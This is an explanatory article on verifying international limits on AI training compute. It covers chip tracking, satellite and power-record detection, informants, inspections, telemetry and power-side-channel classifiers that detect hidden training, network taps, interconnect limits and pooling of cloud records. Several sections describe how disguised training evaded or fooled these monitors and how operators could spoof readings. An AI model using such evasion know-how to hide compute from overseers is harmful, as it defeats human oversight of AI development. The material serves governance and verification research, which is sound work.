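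Chip makers know even less than server makers about where their chips end up. Huang told the Senate that any diversion probably came from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer". A Commerce Department rule from November partly addresses this by adding scrutiny to sales to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Sales records helped investigators, but slowly. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties are examining Nvidia's claim that the government never formally warned it. The indictment that identified Megaspeed's role came roughly two years or more after the investigation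 began. At this pace, a hidden two-year training run might produce its model before an investigation ended.

The alleged scheme was also far bigger than a run at 10^25 FLOP would need. Its $2.5 billion is about 80 times the hardware cost of the 34-site run. In one message quoted in the indictment, the co-founder urged the Chinese executive to order 256 servers, which at eight chips each would hold 2,048 chips, almost four times as many as the 34 sites would. Investigators are more likely to notice a scheme this large, and the known cases give little idea of how many small ones succeed. Smugglers also have to get goods across a border under false papers. If a developer buys chips legally at home, there may be nothing to investigate until training starts.

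### Checking a chip's location

A dummy server that passes a visual inspection would fail location verification, which requires a reply that only a particular chip could have made. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into its hardware, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the key prevents a different machine from answering instead.

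Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply arrives after t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server satisfies

d ≤ 200,000 × t / 2 kilometres

where the division by two allows for the journey in each direction. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres. (Using the speed of light in a vacuum, which nothing can exceed, the limit is 1,500 kilometres.) Several servers in different places give several circles, and the chip must be where they overlap. A slow connection makes the circles larger, so the test may fail to confirm where a chip is, but delay alone can't make a distant chip look close.

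Internet cables rarely follow a straight line, and equipment along the way adds delay, so estimating a chip's location from how long it takes to reply is in practice accurate to perhaps hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, but not to find a building or to tell whether 544 chips are in one hall or in 34 offices around the same city. For a hidden run inside one country, it may be more useful to know that a chip has stopped replying, because that gives inspectors a reason to visit its registered address. On some of those visits, inspectors will find that the chip is broken or in storage.

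The method requires a chip whose owner cannot copy its key. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had suitable keys since the H100, but many older chips lack them. In December 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that could estimate a chip's location from timed replies, initially for its Blackwell generation. Customers choose whether to install it, so it helps honest owners keep track of their chips but does little to find chips that an owner wants to hide.

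The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some kind of check on exported chips. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026), published the next day, reported that the House's final version includes the Act and that Congress was on course to pass the defence bill within days.

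The Act does not necessarily require timed replies. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and "periodic" audits at the customer's site. The final version may differ. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners can prepare for a visit they expect. The alleged dummy servers are a good argument for that view.

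In the March version, the Department has a year from enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until December 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years. Sellers would have to report chips whose location they couldn't confirm, but the Department could decide whether to keep a registry of where every exported chip was and who was using it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

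Even if the tracking works, the Act would do little about a hidden run in the United States, because the March text covers chips only when someone exports them or transfers them abroad. It also leaves out chips that are already abroad, unless they change hands.

### Satellite images and electricity records

If an authority can't track chips, it can look for the data centres that house them. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and large data centres remove that heat with cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how this evidence changes for smaller facilities.

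A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. It could fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks odd. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only air-cooled chillers, which look like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

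Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10-megawatt limit on a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. They also can't rule out undetected facilities well above 10 megawatts if the owners deliberately hide them. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures, but only of the outside of a building, and a foreign state can keep them out of its airspace.

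Electricity records can also help identify data centres, whose power use hardly changes at night, when most businesses use less. The world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough for an agency to check one by one. The agency would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, which have the same steady demand. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts raises the estimate to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary commercial customers have similar loads. The records are most useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of power. Getting the records requires the electricity company's cooperation, which a foreign government can forbid.

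At the same rate of about a kilowatt per chip, a site with 16 H100s draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. The 34-site run would use about half a megawatt in total. The run at 10^26 FLOP would use about 75 megawatts, and satellites could easily find it if it were in one building. If it were divided among 4,706 sites, each would be about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect.

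This leaves a wide range between the registration line at 16 H100s and the satellite limit at about 10,000. An undeclared cluster in that range is illegal under the draft treaty, but satellite images may well miss it. A single cluster of 5,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about seven weeks at the efficiency assumed earlier. Enforcement in this range therefore depends mainly on chip records and informants. Satellites still make hidden runs more expensive, because they deter developers from using the biggest and most efficient buildings.

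Some people worry that a state could hide a data centre from satellites by putting it under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents using 150 to 200 megawatts. Power cables that can carry this much already exist, and seawater provides the cooling. The biggest difficulty is maintenance. A 54-day run by Meta on 16,384 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such faults by hand, which they can't do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Microsoft operated a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney for two years, and fewer than 1% of the servers failed, but nobody could repair those until the capsule came up.

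An underwater cluster would be hard to detect once it was running. In most open coastal waters, its heat would change the surface temperature by less than natural variation does. Underwater microphones might pick up the 100 or 120 hertz hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same sound. Monitoring would work better during construction. Only about 60 ships can lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables required, and their movements are mostly traceable. Ships would also have to keep returning for repairs.

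Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it much easier to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building than at sea. Using the sea would help even less for a run split among small sites, because satellites already can't distinguish a 16-chip site on land from neighbouring buildings.

### Informants

Dividing a run makes each building harder to see, but every extra site usually adds people who might report it. If N people know enough to report the run, and each has a probability p of doing so before it ends, the chance of at least one report is

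P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose three people at each site know enough to report the operation, and each has a 1% chance of doing so. With two sites, the chance of at least one report is about 6%. With 34 sites it is 64%, and with the roughly 170 sites that the memory limit would require, it is above 99%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows how quickly the chance can rise with the number of sites.

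The formula probably overstates how likely the authority is to find out. It assumes that people decide independently, but a developer would choose staff for their loyalty, and colleagues influence one another. The same technician might look after several sites. People who install servers may not know that the servers are being used for a forbidden run. The authority also has to distinguish true reports from mistaken and malicious ones.

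Rewards for informants could raise p. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which two US senators introduced in April 2025, would pay people who report export violations 10% to 30% of the fines collected as a result. The Business Times does not list it among the three export-control bills in the December defence package. Like the Chip Security Act, it concerns exports, so a different programme would be needed to reward an employee who reported an American company's hidden run in the US.

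Informants also need protection from their employers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and other employees weren't illegal. A binding limit on training would partly solve this, because anyone reporting a run above the limit would be reporting a violation.

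States are much better than companies at keeping people quiet. Their staff may be soldiers or officials under secrecy laws, and the local police work for the government that is breaking the agreement. An informant has to reach a foreign government, and may never be able to collect a reward safely. If p falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of a report from 34 sites falls from 64% to 1%. With 170 sites, it is still only 5%. Some people still take the risk: Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, revealed details of Israel's secret nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, and then spent 18 years in prison.

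### Following the money

However many sites a developer uses, it still has to pay for the whole run, and the money usually comes from one place. Each site in the 34-site run would have roughly $900,000 worth of hardware, an unremarkable order for a business, but the orders together come to about $31 million. Investigators can look for a single payer behind many purchases, leases and electricity accounts. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the Chinese executive financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated the shipments, so the payments connect buyers who might otherwise look unrelated.

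Payments are among the few traces that do not fade as sites shrink to 16 chips, so financial intelligence deserves more attention than it gets. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for verifying international AI agreements. Seven included a registry of chip locations and six included satellite surveillance, but only two included financial intelligence.

To use them, an authority needs information from many companies at once. In the United States, banks report suspicious transactions to one office at the Treasury, which can connect deposits at different banks. Chip sellers, server makers and cloud providers would need to report to a similar office, including orders too small to concern any one company. The method would still miss a developer that already owned its chips, because it would make no new purchase. It would also be of limited use against a state, which can pay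 through its own agencies and banks and refuse requests for their records.

### Challenge inspections

When records, images or tips raise suspicions about a site, someone has to inspect it. Six of the eight sets of proposals include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites suspected of breaking an agreement. The authority can do much the same within its own country with a search warrant, if its evidence satisfies a court. For inspections between countries, the inspected government must have agreed in advance to let inspectors in.

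Governments have been reluctant to demand inspections of suspected sites under arms control treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member to demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. No member did so in the first 28 years, although inspectors made thousands of routine visits to declared sites. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another of cheating. It will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and it may have to reveal how it got its information. These risks would be harder to justify for a site with 16 chips, which might be lawful even if the tip was accurate.

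In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency asked North Korea for a special inspection. The agency's samples did not match the amount of plutonium the country had declared, and it wanted to visit two undeclared sites that might explain the difference. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The accounting had exposed a problem and the refusal strengthened the suspicion, but inspectors still didn't get in. An authority that traced missing chips to a foreign state could likewise have good evidence of a violation but no access to the machines.

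Slow inspections are another problem. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a government gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country, and it can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site. A chemical plant would still be there after that delay, but two people with a van could remove sixteen H100s, which fit in two servers, in an afternoon.

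## Telling training from other work on monitored chips

An inspector who gets into a building in time still has to find out what its chips are doing, because the same servers can train a model or run a finished one to answer customers' requests (inference). Most rules on training don't restrict inference. For example, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban large training runs but let companies keep serving existing models. The authority therefore needs a way to tell training from inference, preferably without reading customers' messages or the developer's code.

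An authority can tell training from other work only on chips that someone already monitors, in declared facilities or at cloud companies. Monitoring those chips won't reveal an unregistered site, but a developer will find it harder to train in secret on chips the authority has already counted.

### The traces that training leaves

Each round of training has three stages. The forward pass produces the model's predictions, the backward pass calculates the corrections, and the update applies them. Inference needs only the forward pass.

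The backward pass accounts for four of the six operations in the formula C ≈ 6ND. Training on a passage of text therefore takes about three times as much computation and energy as reading it during inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, regard this as the hardest trace to remove. A developer can spread the energy use over a longer period or train less, but it can't train the model without the extra work.

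The authority can't use total energy alone to identify training, because it seldom knows how much text a chip has processed. Other simple measures also overlap between training and other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip, and 101 had a balance of calculation and memory traffic within the range for training. Detectors therefore rely on patterns over time.

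One such pattern arises because chips that train together calculate at high power, then wait while they exchange corrections. In the published measurements used in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this happens about once a second, and power falls by about 30% each time. Inference usually has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In training, the chip's power also dips briefly during the update stage, which depends more on memory speed than on calculation. Training also tends to keep power high for as long as it lasts, and inference draws less, according to measurements from Microsoft's cloud.

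### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's chips already produce telemetry, or readings of how hard they are working. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these readings, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the amount of data going in and out. The readings reveal nothing about the content of the data, and collecting them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip.

The experiment covered nine chip models, from a laptop part to the B200, and 1,404 runs totalling about 117 chip-hours. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 that Rahman and Tajdari disguised. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers then built a classifier, a program that labels each 30-second stretch of readings as training or not. It takes a vote among 400 decision trees, each of which applies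 a series of simple tests to the readings.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen before. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. When Rahman and Tajdari built it with data from eight chip models and tested it on undisguised jobs on the ninth, accuracy never fell below 99.4%. An authority could therefore probably use one classifier for many kinds of Nvidia chip, though nobody has tested it on chips from other makers.

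Disguised training was harder to catch. In five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. The original version, trained only on ordinary jobs, missed one kind of disguise completely. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. Its accuracy on disguises absent from its training, which is a fairer test, averaged 92.2% across all the kinds they tried.

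The worst results came in the last round, when the disguises exploited a copy of the previous classifier. That classifier missed up to 94% of this training. A retrained version caught between 43% and 87% of each kind of disguised training it had not seen before. An authority should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it often. Both will be difficult if dozens of cloud companies have to run the software themselves.

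Training spread over several chips was much harder to disguise than training on one, because traffic between the chips gives the classifier more information. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised multi-chip training. However, no run used more than one eight-chip server, so the result is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on clusters of thousands of chips. It is more relevant to small sites, which may have only one or two servers.

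All these figures assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company monitors a customer, because the customer controls its own programs but not the machine underneath. A company that owns its chips could send the authority false readings. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari say that the chips would need a protected way to take readings, signatures to prove where the readings came from, and a check that nobody had altered the monitoring software. These protections do not yet exist in the form required, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

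### Measuring the electricity from outside

The authority could attach its own instruments to the power supply instead of relying on the owner's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) tested this on a single H200 by clamping a probe around its power cables and measuring the current ten million times a second. A "side channel" is any physical effect, such as current or heat, that reveals what a machine is doing.

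They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The update stage of training was the easiest to identify.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by between 28% and 69%, so a developer would need more time or chips to finish the same run. For three of the four, the classifier caught at least 99% of the training even though it had not been trained on that type of disguise. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the dip during the update raised this to at least 98%, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may work less well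 against a new one.

The probe removes the need to trust the chip's own readings, but it requires access inside the server and probably a continuing presence at the site. The authority must also be sure that nobody has moved or replaced the probe. For a large data centre, that could mean protecting thousands of probes.

A single meter on a building's electricity supply would be much simpler. Kimpson and colleagues' October study of data-centre power found that two readings a second could be enough. The rhythm of a real run's power use drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so their program tracks it from moment to moment, using a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. In simulated five-minute recordings, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of recordings without training.

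They also tested eight ways to disguise training. Most had almost no effect, but the strongest hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a daily false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. In a small real experiment, training with this disguise also needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If the increase were similar for large models, hiding a run this way would nearly double the compute it needs.

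The detection rates come entirely from simulations, because data-centre companies don't publish detailed power measurements. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part of their simulation on published figures but had to devise the inference part themselves. Some ordinary training runs have longer steps than their program can detect, so a working version would have to search a wider range of rhythms.

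A building meter would also work better at large facilities than at small ones. Much of the rhythm comes from many chips pausing together, and a single chip's measured power varied by only about 0.4%. Nobody has shown whether the rhythm would be visible at a site with 16 chips, particularly if they shared a meter with an office.

### Checking work against a declaration

A classifier has to recognise every disguise a developer might invent. The alternative is to have the operator declare in advance what its chips will do, then record what that work looks like and flag anything different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) was the first study to test this approach with measurements from outside the chip.

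Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200. The detector learned only from recordings of the declared work, which consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. It still flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained deliberately disguised training. On a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference. Episodes that set off a new alarm typically did so after three seconds.

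The detector raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and ran inference for less than half an hour. With so little data, the results are statistically consistent with as many as six false alarms an hour, which would be far too many for a large facility. The study also used one small model on one chip, while a real operator might declare hundreds of different jobs.

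The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. If they omit a type of declared work, the detector raises false alarms whenever the chip does that work, but the authority will at least notice the problem. If training gets into the recordings, the detector can learn to accept it and then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore need to control what the chips do during recording. They also need to record on several days, because a detector using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

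Inspectors can check for this kind of failure by running known training and seeing whether the detector flags it. A working detector flagged all of it, while one that Kimpson had spoiled with an unsuitable reference flagged 0.17%. The check isn't conclusive, because a faulty detector can flag ordinary training and still miss a disguised run.

Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on these new recordings. The version they retrained on disguised training labelled every instance of prompt-reading as training. The version without that retraining made this mistake only 2.4% of the time, but it completely missed one of the hidden runs. A classifier's accuracy on the recordings it was built for is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on others.

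### What an alarm is worth

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when it is looking for something rare. Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 servers, of which 10 are secretly training a model, and uses a classifier with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

True alarms: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306

The authority catches nearly every training server, but only about one alarm in 32 is correct. The reported accuracy of 98.2% doesn't show this because more than half of the runs in the experiment were training. Among these 10,000 servers, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate but would catch no training.

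Those error rates are for a single 30-second reading, and there are 2,880 such readings in a day. If the errors were random, each server doing other work would cause about 88 false alarms a day. An authority could remove most of these by ignoring isolated alarms, as Kimpson did by requiring three flagged readings out of five. That wouldn't help with jobs that look like training however long the authority watches. Such jobs probably exist, because extending the readings to as much as two minutes never raised the classifier's accuracy above 99.0%.

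A second kind of measurement would help more. If it had a 1% false-alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, it would cut the 306 false alarms to about three. In practice the mistakes would overlap somewhat, because a job that resembles training in the chip's own power reading will often resemble it on an outside meter too. The authority could also adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but the classifier would then miss more training.

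A correct alarm doesn't prove a violation either. Most training is lawful, and even the draft treaty would allow small runs. In Kimpson's method, an alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared jobs unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish guilt. The investigator would ask the operator for an explanation, check it against records of customers and jobs, and perhaps combine the alarm with those from other providers.

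The authority and the operator should agree on this procedure beforehand. In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya warns that an agreement between rival states would soon collapse if they treated every technical fault as cheating. But if they accept faults as an excuse too readily, a cheater can always claim a fault.

Power measurements are also a poor guide to the size of a run, which compute thresholds depend on. The energy per operation varies with the type of calculation and the numbers involved, so the same energy use can represent very different amounts of computing. Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because some types of calculation run faster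 than the declared type. They also constructed a schedule that matched the expected energy while at least 41% stayed hidden.

If the authority could also re-run the declared work under the observed conditions, and further restricted how the chips operated, the margin fell to 5.9%. That is a large improvement, but in a facility with 10,000 H100s, 5.9% is still equivalent to 590 chips. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months.

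### Keeping a record of network traffic

To re-run declared work, the authority needs a reliable record of what went into the chips and what came out. It could get one from network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares several places to put network taps. Taps between individual chips would show the most, but they would be very difficult to install. Taps on the cables between servers are more practical, but they miss what happens inside each server. Taps where cables leave the building are the cheapest. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that these would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Taps on the much busier connections inside would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, even if they recorded only random samples.

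Operators won't let a foreign government copy their models or their customers' messages, so in Cankaya's design the tap sends the authority only a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and it changes if anyone alters them. The operator keeps the data. Later, the authority picks hashes at random and asks for the matching data, which the operator loads into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre. These computers check that the data match the hash, repeat the declared calculation, and compare the results. They report only whether the work was as declared.

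Checking a small sample of records can be enough to detect undeclared work. If 1% of the records came from undeclared work and checking such a record always exposed it, 500 random checks would have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one. If the share were 0.1%, the chance would be 39%, so the authority would have to check far more records to be confident of finding a small violation in a busy data centre.

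Rival governments would also have to trust the equipment. Cankaya considers it almost impossible to make a complex chip that two hostile states would both accept, because researchers have shown that a factory can sabotage a chip in ways that even an electron microscope may miss. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that does not need one. Simple optical splitters, which both sides can inspect, give them identical copies of the data, and each side uses its own processors to check the other's output. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

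No one has yet tested the full system against a determined opponent. It works only if no data can leave by an unmonitored route, so it needs guards, cameras and regular inspections of the wiring. These measures cost little compared with a data centre worth billions, but they would be hard to justify at every site with two servers.

### Limiting the connections between chips

The authority could instead try to make large-scale training impractical on chips intended for inference, which would reduce its need to detect such training. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose dividing chips into small groups, or pods, with fast connections within each pod but links between pods that are too slow for ordinary training. The aim is to make a large run take, for example, 100 times longer.

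This idea began as the "fixed set" that Kulp and others proposed in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it could be built into the hardware. Each chip would have fast connections only to the other chips in its pod and very little bandwidth to anything outside it. A looser version would replace the permanent pods with an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or the total speed of their connections.

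Such restrictions, called interconnect limits, work because inference sends far less data between pods than training does. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) illustrates this with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. During ordinary training, each copy of the model has to send about 1.3 terabytes of corrections at every step, or roughly 100 gigabytes a second. A pod of 72 chips running the finished model sends and receives mostly text, at about 1.4 megabytes a second, which is less by a factor of around 100,000.

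A prototype published in July 2026 had two servers with two chips each. Software on each server measured the traffic between the two servers. Ordinary training used 2 to 3 gigabytes a second, while inference with text averaged about 10 kilobytes a second. The proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second could either trigger an alarm or act as a hard cap.

Another test used DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, with the two servers synchronising only once every 500 steps. This cut total traffic about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to around 100 gigabytes. Each synchronisation still caused a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, far above the limit, and the software detected it.

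A hard cap would be less effective against this kind of training than the alarm was. The model had 8 billion parameters, so one set of corrections at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes, which would take nearly four and a half hours to send at 1 megabyte a second. If each step took four seconds, as in the example from Kryś and colleagues, 500 steps would take about 33 minutes. The run would be about nine times slower, well short of the hundredfold delay that Scher and Thiergart had in mind. It would also be sending data almost continuously, at about 3.6 gigabytes an hour, which would trigger Sarbakysh and Moskvin's second alarm for anything above 2 gigabytes an hour.

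Some legitimate work would come close to the alarm limits or exceed them. Generating images produced peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, even at only one request every two seconds. An hour at that rate would total 2.5 gigabytes, setting off the second alarm. The 72-chip pod in the DeepSeek example would exceed the 1-megabyte limit with text alone, so the authority would have to set limits by pod size and type of work. It would also need an exception for loading a model onto the chips, which briefly exceeds any sensible limit.

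The prototype's most serious weakness is that its software runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable", meaning an operator could easily make it report false figures. They consider it suitable for building confidence between parties that already have some trust in each other. A stricter version would need protected hardware or a separate device on the cable. They also tested it on only four chips, with small models and a basic form of DiLoCo. They did not test newer methods of distributed training, which send less data.

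They also did not test two common ways of improving an existing model. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones. Most of the work is inference and relatively little is ordinary training, so the traffic between pods may be much lower. Small-update training changes only a small fraction of the parameters, so there are fewer corrections to send. If either method stayed below the limit, a developer could make an existing model considerably more capable without setting off an alarm, which the draft treaty's limit on further training is supposed to prevent.

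Interconnect limits also don't prevent training inside a single pod. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a pod with 72 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about ten and a half months. A pod with 72 B200s, which have the capacity of about 162 H100s, would reach it in less than five. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take the B200s nearly four years, so limiting pods to this size protects much better against larger runs. Smaller pods would be safer but might not be able to run the largest models.

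*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects interconnect limits to bring modest benefits in the near term and lose value as distributed training improves. That seems right for limits that apply only in declared facilities, because the owner of a hidden site would not install them. A fixed set built into the chips would still apply after someone moved them to an unregistered building. It would make the chips much less useful for a run split across many sites, but it would not affect the millions of chips that companies have already bought.

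## Linking separate sites to one training run

Several training sites may be working on different models. A university might have servers in four departments, each training its own model, with none large enough to need reporting. To show that a developer has crossed a compute threshold, the authority must establish that the sites contributed to one model and then add up their compute. Rahman warns that a regulator who has found one site may still be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

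The authority has its best chance when the developer rents its chips, because cloud companies keep detailed records of what their customers use.

### What cloud providers know

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for using those records. A customer has to tell its provider how many chips it wants, of what type and for how long, so that the provider can reserve them. To look after its equipment, the provider also measures the traffic between its servers, the data going in and out, and the electricity each job uses. Some providers also record how busy each chip is. Providers don't collect the customer's code, data or training settings, which are private.

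An investigator also needs to know who ordered each job. Providers already hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and the internet addresses they log in from. In a know-your-customer check, the provider verifies the customer's identity, much as a bank does before opening an account. A thorough check also covers who owns the customer.

Seferis and Fist propose that providers then report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports could use code numbers instead of names to protect customers' privacy. But every provider would have to use the same number for the same customer, or nobody could match the records.

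### Adding up the jobs

The proposal uses two programs, one to screen individual jobs and one to add up those that might belong together. The screening program classifies a job as training if the customer declares it as such. Otherwise, it compares three measurements with set limits: the job's total operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its servers. A job above all three limits counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as "potentially training". For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of about 10^24 on total operations, low enough to catch one part of a divided run.

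The screening program only measures quantities, whereas a classifier looks for patterns that a developer can disguise. A disguise can add activity to a job, but it can't remove the operations that training requires, so it can't bring the job below the limits. However, a lot of ordinary work will also exceed the limits. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a thousand H100s answering customers' questions would pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

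The summing program takes all of one customer's suspected training jobs and looks at every period in which they ran. For each period it does three things:

1. It adds up the compute of jobs that followed one another, because a developer can save a partly trained model at the end of one job and continue training it in the next.
2. It adds up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
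3. It combines the two, in case the developer divided the run both ways.

The program marks the customer for inspection if any total reaches the legal threshold, or if the jobs together are fast enough to train a frontier model within about three or four years.

Suppose a developer runs twenty jobs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, four at each of five providers, and the legal threshold is 10^26:

One job: 6 × 10^24 FLOP

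One provider: 4 × 6 × 10^24 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

All five providers: 20 × 6 × 10^24 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

Every job exceeds the screening limit, so each provider would know that four of its jobs might be training. But no provider's jobs add up to even a quarter of the legal threshold, so only someone with the records of all five can discover that the developer has exceeded it by 20%. Under the European threshold of 10^25, by contrast, each provider could find a violation in its own records.

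A job of this size would occupy about 1,500 H100s for three months. Twenty such jobs in a row would take five years, so a developer in a hurry would have to run many at the same time. The summing program would add those up only if there were evidence that they were exchanging data.

### How far the method would work

Seferis and Fist conclude that detecting compute structuring is "probably both feasible and practical", but they did not test either program on real cloud records. They note that the job records some providers have published don't represent frontier training. So nobody knows how many hidden runs the method would catch or how many lawful customers it would flag.

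They assume that only a few cloud companies would have to share records, because fewer than ten can host the training of a frontier model. But a developer who divides a run doesn't need one of those companies. Any provider with 1,500 suitable chips could host one of the twenty jobs, and a run at a lower threshold could use much smaller providers. The scheme would therefore have to include small cloud companies and firms that resell computing power from larger ones.

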